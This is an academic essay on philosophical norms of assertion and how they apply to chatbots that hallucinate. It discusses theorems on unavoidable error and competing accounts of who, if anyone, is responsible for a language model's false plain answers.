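# Norms of assertion for language models that cannot guarantee the truth of their answers

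## Assertion, its norms, and why language models make errors

A norm of assertion is a rule about when a speaker may state something outright. Philosophers, with human speakers in mind, have argued for about thirty years over whether a speaker must know what she states, need only believe it with good reason, or need only meet some weaker standard. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in the same declarative sentences as people. Some of those sentences are false, and neither grammar nor tone shows which. Anyone who builds or relies on such a system therefore faces a practical version of the philosophers' question: what may the system state plainly, and what should it qualify or leave out?

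### Assertion and its neighbours

An assertion is the act of presenting something as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example of a person who says "There is beer in the fridge." The question "Is there a beer in the fridge?" and the command "Put a beer in the fridge!" are also about beer in the fridge, but neither is an assertion. Philosophers since Gottlob Frege have called this a difference in force, which is what a speaker does with a content, as opposed to the content itself. A content can also be part of an assertion without being asserted. For example, someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not claimed that it is raining.

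Force also separates assertion from quotation and fiction. A person who quotes a newspaper asserts that the newspaper printed certain words, not that they are true. An actor who says on stage "I'm in the biology department" gives the audience no reason to think that he works there. Guessing aloud is harder to separate from assertion, because a guess also puts something forward as true, only less firmly. The philosopher John Turri, whose proposal appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, ranks such acts by how much credibility each requires of the speaker. Conjecturing requires less than asserting, and guaranteeing requires more.

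### The candidate norms

A norm of assertion regulates the speaker's epistemic standing, meaning whether she knows the claim, believes it or has evidence for it. Politeness, relevance and legality are separate standards, which also apply to questions and orders. A woman who blurts out a secret she promised to keep does wrong, but she still satisfies the norm of assertion if she knows that what she said is true. Someone who lies to save a life breaks the norm and may have done the right thing.

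Timothy Williamson gave the modern debate its form in 1996. One must assert a claim, he proposed, only if the claim has a certain property, and the dispute is over which property that is. The main candidates fit on a line each:

- Knowledge norm: assert something only if you know it.
- Justified-belief norm: assert something only if you believe it with justification, even if it turns out false.
- Reasonable-belief norm: assert something only if it would be reasonable for you to believe it, and partly for that reason, whether or not you do believe it.
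- Truth norm: assert something only if it is true.
- Belief norm: assert something only if you believe it.

Williamson defends the knowledge norm. Jonathan Kvanvig defends a justified-belief norm, and Jennifer Lackey defends a reasonable-belief norm, which is closely related to Igor Douven's requirement of "rational credibility" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Knowledge Norms*). The knowledge norm is the strictest of the five, at least if knowledge requires justification as well as truth and belief, as most philosophers suppose. The other two, the truth norm and the belief norm, are useful mainly for contrast. Taken alone, the truth norm does not require the speaker to have evidence, and the belief norm allows a speaker to assert a hunch as long as they believe it.

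Every rule on the list has the form "only if". It limits what a speaker may say but never requires her to speak, so she can follow them all by staying silent. This is trivial for people, who are silent most of the time, but it matters more for a chatbot, which is expected to respond when asked a question.

Williamson also claims that the norm is constitutive of asserting, as the rules of chess are constitutive of chess. Those rules make certain movements of wooden pieces count as moves in a game, rather than regulating an activity that existed before them. In the same way, on his view, an act is an assertion because it is subject to the norm. An act can be subject to the norm without obeying it, so a liar still asserts.

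The claim that a norm defines assertion has drawn more criticism than any single norm. Peter Pagin points out that chess players rarely disagree about the rules and can look them up when they do, whereas competent speakers who have studied assertion for decades disagree about its norm. John MacFarlane and Ishani Maitra doubt that naming an obligation tells us what kind of act carries it. Herman Cappelen denies that there is a single act of assertion, because our expectations vary so much from one setting to another. Apart from Cappelen's, these objections count more against defining assertion by a norm than against holding it to one. A rule to keep to the right binds drivers even though it isn't part of what driving is. Similarly, we can judge plain statements by the norms on the list without deciding whether any of them is part of what asserting is.

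### Breach and excuse

Suppose you have had a cat for years, and a friend asks whether you have any pets. You reply, "I have a cat at home." Unknown to you, thieves have stolen the cat, so your answer is false. It breaks the truth norm and the knowledge norm but satisfies the justified-belief norm.

Hardly anyone would blame you, and defenders of the stricter norms agree, saying that you have an excuse. An excuse is a reason not to blame someone who has broken a norm, but they have still broken it. Charles Peirce had already allowed for excuses when he held an asserter liable to penalties for a falsehood "unless he has a definite and sufficient excuse" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

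Keith DeRose makes the same point by asking two questions about any assertion: did it comply with the rule, and did the speaker have reason to think that it complied? The answers come apart in both directions. Say that you had told your friend, meaning to deceive, that you had no cat at home. Thanks to the thieves this would have been true. You would have kept the truth norm by accident and earned no credit for it. (You would still have broken the knowledge norm, since you did not know that the cat was gone.)

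Lackey, Kvanvig and others find this appeal to excuses too convenient. They argue that if reasonably believing that you comply with the norm is enough to escape criticism, then that reasonable belief is the real condition on asserting and the norm should state it. Their opponents reply that "excuse" is the right word because something went wrong. The two camps can therefore agree about whom to blame and still disagree about whether a careful but false statement breaches the norm.

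### How a language model arrives at an answer

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Training shapes these probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, developers fit the model to an enormous body of text so that it predicts such text well, which produces a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model, often to reduce falsehoods. Many chatbots can also search the web and add what they find to the model's input before it answers.

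This procedure does not separate questions that the training text answers from questions that it leaves open. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents and an obscure person's in one or none, but a model can produce a date for either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

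The scatter of those dates indicates how confident the system is. A system's confidence in a claim is the probability that the claim is true, according to the system's internal signals or repeated answers. A system that returns the same date nine times out of ten shows more confidence than one that returns a new date each time. Because any fact can be phrased in many ways, confidence applies to the claim rather than to one string of words. For this reason, Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, analyse pieces of information rather than the probabilities of single tokens.

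A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are true. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated at 30% if it rains on roughly 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated forecaster need not be well informed, since one who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated too. So is a model that gives each date a one in 365 chance of being a stranger's birthday. Further training can make calibration worse. OpenAI's plots for its model GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, show that confidence on multiple-choice questions matched accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less closely afterwards.

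### Four sample answers

Support and truth can combine in four ways, and the norms differ on some of the combinations. The questions and answers below are invented. Each answer is a plain answer, meaning a declarative sentence with no word or number that indicates doubt or a source.

| Question | Plain answer | What lay behind it | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the chemical symbol for gold? | "The chemical symbol for gold is Au." | A great many agreeing texts in the training data | Yes |
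| When does the Millbrook library close on Saturdays? | "The Millbrook library closes at 5 p.m. on Saturdays." | The library's own website, which the chatbot searched | No: the library now closes at 1 p.m., and its staff forgot to change the page |
| When is Ruth Amsel's birthday? | "Ruth Amsel's birthday is 14 March." | No information about the date; the answer changes when the user asks again | Yes, by luck |
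| When is Paul Amsel's birthday? | "Paul Amsel's birthday is 9 July." | No information about the date; the answer changes when the user asks again | No: it is 2 November |

The gold and library answers are both well supported, but the library answer is false, like the remark about the stolen cat. Ruth and Paul Amsel are private people whose names occur in the training text without a date of birth. The chatbot had no better basis for one birthday answer than for the other, and one was right by chance. Both are guesses in the sense that confidence was low, but they aren't worded as guesses, so the reader sees four sentences of the same kind and can't tell which ones had low confidence.

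### What the theorems on unavoidable error prove

There are mathematical proofs behind the common claim that answers like the one about Paul are inevitable. Some are statistical and others computational, and the conditions each kind assumes matter more than the general claim.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem belongs to the statistical family. It assumes, in the model's favor, that the training text contains no errors and that the model generates statements freely, without having to respond to a question. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, where no rule leads from the facts in the training text to those outside it. It also assumes that false candidates far outnumber true ones and that the model is calibrated, in the special sense that its output matches the statistical profile of the text it learned from.

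The argument begins with true facts that are missing from the training text. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the share of any fresh text that would consist of such unseen facts by taking the share of facts in the sample that occur exactly once. A model that matches the profile of the text must give at least about that share of its output to statements it has not seen. The model cannot tell the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that output is false.

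Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that respond to questions and to training data that include "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question occurs only once with a real answer, E is the smallest number of wrong answers open to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20% and N is one billion, the two middle terms are each about half a percentage point, and a model with δ at zero would get at least about 19% of its responses wrong. In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, May 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues again trace a pressure towards error to pretraining and argue that common tests reward guessing.

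The bound does not constrain the gold answer. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to err about facts that the training text repeats, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. Even for arbitrary facts, the bound need not force errors, because δ measures mismatch with the training text, not mismatch between confidence and truth. If a system says "I don't know" wherever the training text would have given a date that the system cannot determine, its output no longer resembles the text, so δ is large and the bound can fall to zero or below. The same system may be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, with 80% of the claims it makes at 80% confidence being true. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a database of fixed questions joined to a calculator, which answers "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinates. In their view, hallucinations are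 inevitable only for base models. Kalai and Vempala had also warned against reading their theorem as proof that hallucinations are inevitable.

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that miscalibration alone does not keep a model from hallucinating. They call a model innovative to the extent that it gives probability to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, an innovative model hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Conversely, if the training data contain only facts, a model that hallucinates must be innovative, because every falsehood lies outside the data. An earlier version of the bound on hallucination weakened as the training text grew, which left open the possibility that enough text would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that continues to innovate.

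Their framework, as they acknowledge, has no notion of truth beyond membership in the source of the training text, and it treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be facts. These assumptions fit the Amsels' birthdays fairly well, but they fit poorly for a sum that no one has written down before, because it follows from the rules of addition.

The computational family of arguments does not use statistics. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) represents the truth as a function that assigns one correct answer to every question, and a model as a computable function meant to reproduce it. The proof lists the models, at every stage of their training, in one column and all possible questions along the top. It then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's output, the correct answer to the second as something other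 than the second model's output, and so on down the diagonal. The resulting truth function is computable, and every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. A variant of the proof makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof is sound, but it takes the models as given and then constructs a truth to defeat them. It therefore does not show that the opening hours of libraries, or anything else people ask about, behave like that truth. Xu and colleagues infer that error is ineliminable in the real world because their formal world is part of it, but the diagonal argument does not support this inference. Their case is stronger for particular tasks that exceed a model's computing time, such as listing every string of length n over two characters, where the number of strings doubles each time n increases by one. They also grant that the theorem does not apply to a model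 with outside sources of knowledge. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts inevitability in the computational sense but argues that errors can become vanishingly rare.

Read literally, Xu and colleagues' definition would count abstaining, or declining to answer, as a failure to match the truth, but their discussion exempts it and treats a model that never answers as one that never hallucinates. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines what a program must leave unanswered to avoid error. In a consistent formal theory of arithmetic with addition and multiplication, some sentences have proofs, some have refutations, and some have neither. Imamura shows from classical results that no computer program can always give a response, say yes to every provable sentence and say no to every refutable one. A program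 that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some questions that the theory settles. This limit does not apply to arithmetic with addition alone, because a method exists for deciding every sentence. These are worst-case results, and Imamura states that they do not provide an estimate of how often a deployed chatbot errs.

Thus a language model must sometimes err if it has to answer every question in a sufficiently hard domain, or if it is a base model that reproduces the profile of its training text. But not every system that may abstain must err. To avoid all errors, such a system has to leave some answerable questions unanswered, and its developer may well decide that a few errors are preferable. Still, no theorem implies that the chatbot had to give a date for Paul Amsel. It could have said that it did not know without violating the norms of assertion, which never require anyone to speak.

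## Deciding whether an output is an assertion, and whose

A norm of assertion binds whoever makes the assertion. Before we can say that the chatbot's answer about Paul Amsel's birthday broke a norm, we need to know whether the answer was an assertion. If it was, the asserter could be the model, the developer that trained it, or the deployer, meaning the organisation that offers it to the public (often the same company as the developer).

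### One sentence in three settings

If a user asks for a short story and it includes the false sentence "The Millbrook library closes at 5 p.m. on Saturdays," nobody has made a claim about a real library. Williams and Bayne (2024) observe in *Chatting with Bots* that people worry less about a chatbot's false statements when the prompt asks for fiction.

Suppose a librarian asks the chatbot to draft a notice of the library's closing time. Once the librarian pins it up, the library is telling visitors when it closes, and the librarian should have checked the time. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), the philosopher Ruyant regards chatbot outputs as props in a game of make-believe, but grants that they become emails, news or scientific prose when people appropriate them. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* says more generally that people who offer words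 to listeners must make those words assertions, because listeners have to take one another's utterances as assertions.

The hard case is a direct answer. A user asks when the library closes, and the chatbot replies with a closing time. The reply is not part of a story, and no person has read and adopted it before it reaches the user.

Language models can take the setting of a statement into account, at least when they judge a human speaker. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Both halves could be true, but it is absurd to assert them together, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. In one version, a woman called Robin sincerely made the statement. In the other, she read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and added the rest as her own comment. When the models reasoned before answering,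 they said Robin made sense more often in the worksheet version, by an average of 53 percentage points. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the increase was only 6 points. Without reasoning, the increases were 40 points for the paradoxical sentences and 15 for the ordinary one.

This does not show that the models assert anything themselves, and it may not even reflect reasoning about Robin. More than 89% of the reasoning texts from the Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore, so these models may have applied a rule they had learned about the paradox.

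### Reasons for and against chatbot assertion

*The Polite Liar* (2025) classifies direct answers as assertions. On this view, a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar has asserted this and claimed to know it. But the wording alone can't determine whether an output is an assertion, since an actor can say the same sentence on stage without asserting it.

Williams and Bayne give three reasons for taking chatbot assertion seriously. First, chatbots plausibly have the function of informing people. People use them partly because their outputs are informative often enough, and many philosophers hold that assertion aims at truth. Second, chatbots seem to switch between different kinds of act. They ask questions, issue warnings, quote and play roles. Anyone who complains of hallucinations also presupposes that some outputs, but not others, present things as facts.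 Third, we expect someone who asserts a claim to defend it when challenged, explain her grounds, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it proves unsupported. Advanced chatbots do all of this imperfectly but impressively, whereas clocks and recorded messages do none of it.

Against this they set four objections:

- Understanding: a speaker must understand what she says, and a system that has only ever processed text may not grasp what "red" or "feathery" means.
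- Attitudes: a speaker must at least be capable of belief and intention. Ants whose tracks happen to spell "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" have not asserted anything.
- Mentalizing, or reasoning about other minds: on Paul Grice's influential account, a speaker intends to produce a belief in the hearer, intends the hearer to recognise this, and intends that recognition to be part of why the hearer forms the belief.
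- Norms: a speaker must stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion, perhaps by understanding them or committing herself to them.

One reply to these objections is that they describe people rather than assertion. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank's computer system that gives a customer, Lucie, a credit score of 550. They find it natural to say that the system "says" she has a low score, though no human was directly involved. According to Williams and Bayne, Cappelen and Dever criticize current theories of assertion as "parochial" and "too anthropocentric", meaning too closely tied to accidental features of human communication. Cappelen and Dever predict that theorists who abstract from these features will find a notion of assertion that fits machine-learning systems.

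Williams and Bayne reply that someone would have to develop such a theory and show that it is better than the existing ones, and that Cappelen and Dever do neither. The charge has some force against the mentalizing requirement because, as Williams and Bayne acknowledge, Grice's conditions may be too demanding even for ordinary adult conversation, which often relies on cruder habits. It has less force against the requirement that norms apply to the speaker, because without that requirement we could no longer use the theory to decide whom to criticise for a false answer.

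### Sanction and the thermometer

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, develop the objection about norms in the most detail. They argue that an entity can make assertions only if it produces outputs with a descriptive function and the agents it interacts with can sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function if it functions to be true or informative. Butlin and Viebahn argue that a base model's outputs fail this requirement for assertion, because they function at most to be probable continuations of a text. Post-training can change this if the developer adjusts the model for correctness or for "groundedness", meaning closeness to reliable sources. It follows that the base models in Kalai and Vempala's theorem don't assert anything, so they break no norm of assertion when they hallucinate.

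The requirement of sanction has three conditions, as Williams and Bayne set them out:

- The people who deal with a speaker keep track of her credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots meet the first condition, because users can track how reliable and consistent a chatbot is. Some may also meet the sensitivity condition, because developers use human ratings to shape a model's dispositions during post-training.

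To show that these two conditions are not enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a feedback button. Users press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Users therefore keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their feedback, but it seems implausible that the thermometer asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it. They think this is because the thermometer has no interests, meaning that nothing is good or bad for it. They say the same of LaMDA, a language model from Google, and Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind. A system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings to have interests, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

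The best objection is that the thermometer lacks much more than interests. Williams and Bayne point out that it can't defend or explain its readings, doesn't switch between kinds of speech and has no abstract states resembling beliefs. If we add these features one by one, it becomes less obvious that it isn't asserting. The example therefore doesn't show that assertion requires interests, even if that is true.

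Butlin and Viebahn can still appeal to the purpose of sanctions. Among people, the risk of a damaged reputation deters careless talk because speakers care about their reputations. If a chatbot has nothing to lose, a user who calls it a liar is only recording an error, and preventing another requires a change to the system.

### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne place chatbots in a middle category, proto-assertion, rather than concluding that they assert. They introduce the category with a toddler who is asked what she did today and answers "zoo!" She has conveyed that she went to the zoo, much as an older sibling would by asserting it. But her grasp of the word may be partial, she is not sensitive to her reputation in the way an adult would be, and there is no robust sense in which losing credibility would be bad for her. She is on the way to asserting, just as a child who takes a few unsteady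 steps is on the way to walking.

With this category in place, the four objections show only that chatbots have the relevant capacities to a limited degree. Blind people can partly understand "red" from its connections to other concepts, and a language model may do something similar. Many leading systems also process images and sound. On belief, Williams and Bayne cite an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of internal activity in two LLaMA models that tracked whether statements were true. When the researchers shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. The evidence that models can reason about other minds is weaker, since they often fail when the tests are changed slightly. However, Williams and Bayne doubt that proto-assertion requires this ability, which children under three arguably lack too.

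Mitchell Green and Jan Michel deny that speech acts such as promising, asserting and betting come in degrees. This seems right about a bet, which the parties have either made or not made. It is less convincing about the toddler, because there is no obvious day on which her answers become assertions.

A more practical problem is that a partial asserter may need to comply only partly with the norm, and calling it a partial asserter doesn't specify how much compliance it needs. The comparison with children suggests an answer. A carer who says "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros" judges the child's statement by the ordinary standard but responds by teaching the child. Similarly, we can judge a chatbot's answer by the full norm and leave the developer to correct the system.

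### Proxy assertion and the missing principal

In a proxy assertion, one party asserts something through the words of another. Philip Nickel applied the idea to machines in 2013 with the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. The father is responsible for what she says. Nickel holds that responsibility for artificial speech likewise lies with persons or companies, "or with nobody at all". Treating a chatbot's output as a proxy assertion avoids the question of whether the chatbot has beliefs or interests, because the party behind it has both or can at least answer for what the chatbot says.

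The principal is the party behind the words, and for many chatbots it's hard to say who that is. Green and Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever it issues, so the department is the principal. Similarly, if the Millbrook library puts a chatbot on its website and endorses its answers, then when the chatbot says the library closes at 5 p.m., the library has told users so. But a general-purpose chatbot answers questions about every library in the country, and its developer's employees may never have heard of Millbrook. Williams and Bayne conclude that the proxy account covers only cases where a person or organisation has endorsed the outputs in advance.

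They also report a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Some proxies only read out a script, so they are conduits and only the principal asserts. Others, such as a spokesperson who answers questions freely, have to interpret what the principal thinks, and they seem to make their own assertions about the principal's views. If chatbots are conduits, the account leaves out how much of the wording and content they supply. If they are like spokespeople, the doubts about understanding and belief return. Chirag Arora's version of the account seems to treat chatbots as conduits, and according to Williams and Bayne it also counts talking clocks and thermometers as making proxy assertions. I don't think this result refutes the account, since a railway company that installs a clock on a platform does in a sense tell passengers the time.

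Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that the proxy account fails even when a company clearly stands behind the product. He accepts the account for purchases, so if you order chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But suppose a later Alexa keeps learning from its owner after the sale, and it tells you that the sun is shining when it's raining. Löhr thinks it would be a mistake to resent Amazon, which neither controlled nor foresaw the remark. Yet an assertion creates a duty to a particular person. Someone who tells you that a bank is open on Sunday owes the truth to you, not to the public at large. Löhr calls the result a speech-act responsibility gap, because we look for someone who owes this duty and find nobody.

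His argument is strongest for a product that changes while its owner uses it, and weaker where only the developer can change the model. No engineer foresaw that the chatbot would give 9 July as Paul Amsel's birthday, but the developer can measure how often the system invents birthdays and train it to invent fewer. Employers, too, are held responsible for things their staff say that no manager could have predicted.

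Löhr thinks the gap leaves us two options. We can broaden our notion of responsibility to include some chatbots, which he prefers, or we can conclude that chatbots don't speak, in which case he thinks we have no language for what they do. The second option seems better than he suggests, because we already have ways of describing devices that inform us without speaking.

### Make-believe and instruments

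Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from the view that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless. He draws support from three common theories, which base meaning on causal or social links between words and things, on speakers' intentions, or on conventions that a speaker could choose not to follow. Still, a person who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the reply "Ouagadougou" has learned something.

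Mallory reconciles the two through make-believe. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot to find a real town. A chatbot's user likewise imagines a speaker and thereby learns about the world. The maker's intentions don't matter, just as a banana can serve as a dagger on stage whatever the farmer intended. The user doesn't have to be deluded, either. Joseph Weizenbaum saw a sign of delusion when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA, his chatbot from the 1960s, but Mallory thinks she was imagining. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) accepts make-believe as an account of factual statements but resists extending it to apologies.

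Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. They think chatbots are closer to human speakers than calculators are, in substance as well as appearance. A further difficulty for users is that make-believe explains how an output can inform them, but not which outputs to trust. Mallory leaves that question to a separate theory because different systems deserve different levels of trust.

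Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from the ethics of conversation. His argument has six steps:

1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly.
2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
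4. To assert, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present language models can't assert.

The second step rests on reciprocity. In a joint activity, anyone who benefits from another's respect without returning it is free-riding. If you ask a lost stranger at a station whether he needs help, then wish him luck and leave as he starts to explain, you have wronged him. But if you close the browser tab while a chatbot is answering, you owe it nothing. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has nothing like discursive respect for you, because otherwise you would owe it respect in return.

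This inference is open to doubt. Almotahari allows that an adult can show discursive respect to a small child without being owed it in return, because the adult is a caretaker. One could say that a chatbot has a similar role towards its user. If so, the fact that the user owes it no such respect is little evidence of how it weighs the user's goals. Almotahari also uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for one way of passing on knowledge, and grants that young children assert in the everyday sense. If the norms apply to everyday assertions too, his argument doesn't exempt chatbots from them.

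Almotahari suggests that language models may instead pass on knowledge the way reliable clocks do. He borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell us things, and indicators, which we can learn things from. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller argued that an airport announcement informs passengers in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes it. Almotahari replies that passengers rely on the employee's cooperation but only on the computer's reliability.

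### Who must satisfy the norm

In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili proposes a pluralist answer. Machine outputs satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which explains why language models seem to assert in one sense but not in another. On one such conception, which Marsili discusses elsewhere, to assert something is to commit oneself to its truth. Pluralism explains the disagreement well, but a misinformed user can't use it to decide whom to blame. For that we have to choose the conception that suits the purpose. The output's function matters most for preventing false answers, and liability to sanction matters most for assigning blame.

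The table draws out what each position implies for a plain answer that no user has yet adopted.

| Position | Who must satisfy the norm | What supplements or replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Broader theory of assertion (Cappelen and Dever) | The model | Nothing, if such a theory succeeds |
| Proto-assertion (Williams and Bayne) | The model, in part | Correction by the developer |
| Sanction (Butlin and Viebahn) | Nobody, unless a person or company speaks through the model | A reliability standard |
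| Proxy assertion (Nickel, Arora) | The developer or deployer | A reliability standard where there is no principal |
| Broader responsibility (Löhr) | The model | A new account of how a chatbot can be responsible |
| Make-believe (Mallory) | Nobody | A reliability standard, as for measuring devices |
| Cooperative respect (Almotahari) | Nobody | A reliability standard, as for clocks |
| Pluralism (Marsili) | Depends on the conception of assertion | Depends on the conception of assertion |

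A reliability standard concerns how often an instrument is right under stated conditions. It applies to the procedure rather than to a single output, so the answers about Ruth and Paul Amsel rate the same, even though one was right by luck. The library answer came from a generally good procedure that happened to receive a bad input.

People still have duties under this standard. Löhr quotes an example from Andreas Matthias about a lift that learns from traffic in its building and strands an executive on the 34th floor. Matthias argues that the manufacturer isn't responsible for that delay, but may be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual fails to disclose the danger. A developer that publishes an accuracy figure for its chatbot is making an ordinary assertion, so the norm applies to it directly. The developer can also adopt written honesty rules for the model, whether or not the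 outputs are assertions.

Chatbots are harder to certify than thermometers, however, because a thermometer measures one quantity over a marked range, while a chatbot responds to almost any question. Suppose one question in twenty asks for an obscure person's birthday, and the chatbot gets all of these wrong and everything else right. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but a user who asks for one of these birthdays will always get a false date. A useful standard therefore must set a minimum accuracy for each kind of question, and the system must withhold plain answers to the kinds where it misses that minimum.

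That is close to what the norms of assertion require of a speaker, so a developer who thinks chatbots never assert still has a reason to stop the system from giving Paul's birthday. The choice of position matters more for the library answer. That answer breaches the truth and knowledge norms, perhaps with an excuse, but it can count as one of the errors a reliability standard permits. A user who arrives at 3 p.m. and finds the door locked can complain to the library if the chatbot was speaking for it. If she used a general-purpose chatbot that spoke for nobody, no one has broken their word to her, though she can report a fault.

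## Working out what a plain answer vouches for

A user who reads that the Millbrook library closes at 5 p.m. on Saturdays learns a closing time. She also seems to learn that the chatbot had some basis for giving it, though the sentence doesn't mention one. To vouch for a claim is to convey to other people that it has such a basis. None of the four sample answers contains the words "I checked" or "I know", so if the chatbot vouches for anything in them, it does so only through their form. If it does, the answer about Paul Amsel misled the user about both the date and whether the chatbot had any basis for it. The answer about Ruth gave the right date but still misled the user about the basis.

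### Moore's paradox

Much of the support for the idea that assertions carry such a message comes from Moore's paradox, the puzzle behind the worksheet experiment described above. G. E. Moore's own example, from 1942, was "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." Both halves could be true, since people forget outings. Moore's friends could say this about him, and he could say that he once went to the pictures and later didn't believe it. The statement is absurd only when he asserts it about himself and his current belief.

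The usual explanation has four steps:

1. The two halves are consistent, so their meanings alone don't produce the clash.
2. The clash disappears when a speaker reads the words from a page or supposes them for the sake of argument, so it must come from the act of asserting.
3. That act produces a clash only if someone who asserts the first half thereby represents herself as believing it.
4. The second half denies the belief, so she presents herself in two incompatible ways.

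Moore put the third step more loosely, saying that an asserter implies that he "believes or knows the thing in question" (quoted by Zheng and colleagues). "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds wrong too, and some philosophers go a step further and take this as evidence for the knowledge norm.

It is unclear whether chatbots believe anything, but we can write a similar sentence that doesn't mention belief: "Paul Amsel's birthday is 9 July, but I have no information about his birthday." Both halves could be true, since a guess can be right, but the sentence is as odd as Moore's. The first half must therefore convey that the date is based on some information.

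Zheng and colleagues discuss a case that suggests a plain statement vouches for the speaker's grounds more than for her belief. A visitor to a glass skywalk has seen the inspection results and watched many people cross safely, but she still steps back and expects the glass to give way. If she says, "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is," she makes sense. She is vouching for the evidence and reporting that her feelings don't yet match it. If this reading is right, a chatbot's answer can have or lack the grounds that a plain statement vouches for, whether or not chatbots have beliefs.

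### The right to ask "How do you know?"

If a colleague tells you that the bank is open on Sunday, you may ask her how she knows. Because she made a statement, she can't reply that she never claimed to know, as she could if she had only asked a question or told a story.

Marsili uses such challenges to define commitment to a claim, which he divides into two parts. Accountability means being open to criticism if the claim turns out to be false. Discursive responsibility is the duty to respond to a legitimate challenge by defending the claim or taking it back. A speaker can defend it by giving reasons or by referring the challenger to someone whose word she relied on. To assert something, she must take on both parts by explicitly presenting the claim as true.

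A plain statement vouches for more than a guess does. Suppose one person says, "Luca kissed Mara last night," and another says, "I guess that Luca kissed Mara last night." You can fairly ask either of them, "What makes you think that?" But if you ask, "Is that true?", only the guesser can reply that she doesn't know and merely thinks it likely.

A speaker can be responsible for a plain statement even when a challenge to it would be out of place. Marsili calls it redundant to ask "Is that true?" about "I am uttering a sentence," because the matter is already settled. The same question about the order "Eat the damn cake!" is illegitimate, because an order contains no claim to defend. A chemist has no reason to ask how the chatbot knows that the symbol for gold is Au, but her question would be redundant rather than illegitimate.

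The other sample answers show that an answer can satisfy one part of commitment without the other. The library answer is open to criticism because it is false, but if asked "How do you know?", the chatbot can point to the library's website. Ruth's date is correct, but the chatbot has nothing to point to. Paul's date is wrong, and the chatbot can't defend it either. On Marsili's account, then, someone who gives a plain answer vouches that it is true and that they can defend it.

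### Speaker, genre and source

This argument assumes that somebody bears the commitment. According to Butlin and Viebahn, a chatbot has no reputation to lose, just like their thermometer. If no person or company speaks through the chatbot either, nobody is open to criticism or has a duty to reply. One could conclude that the sentence vouches for nothing.

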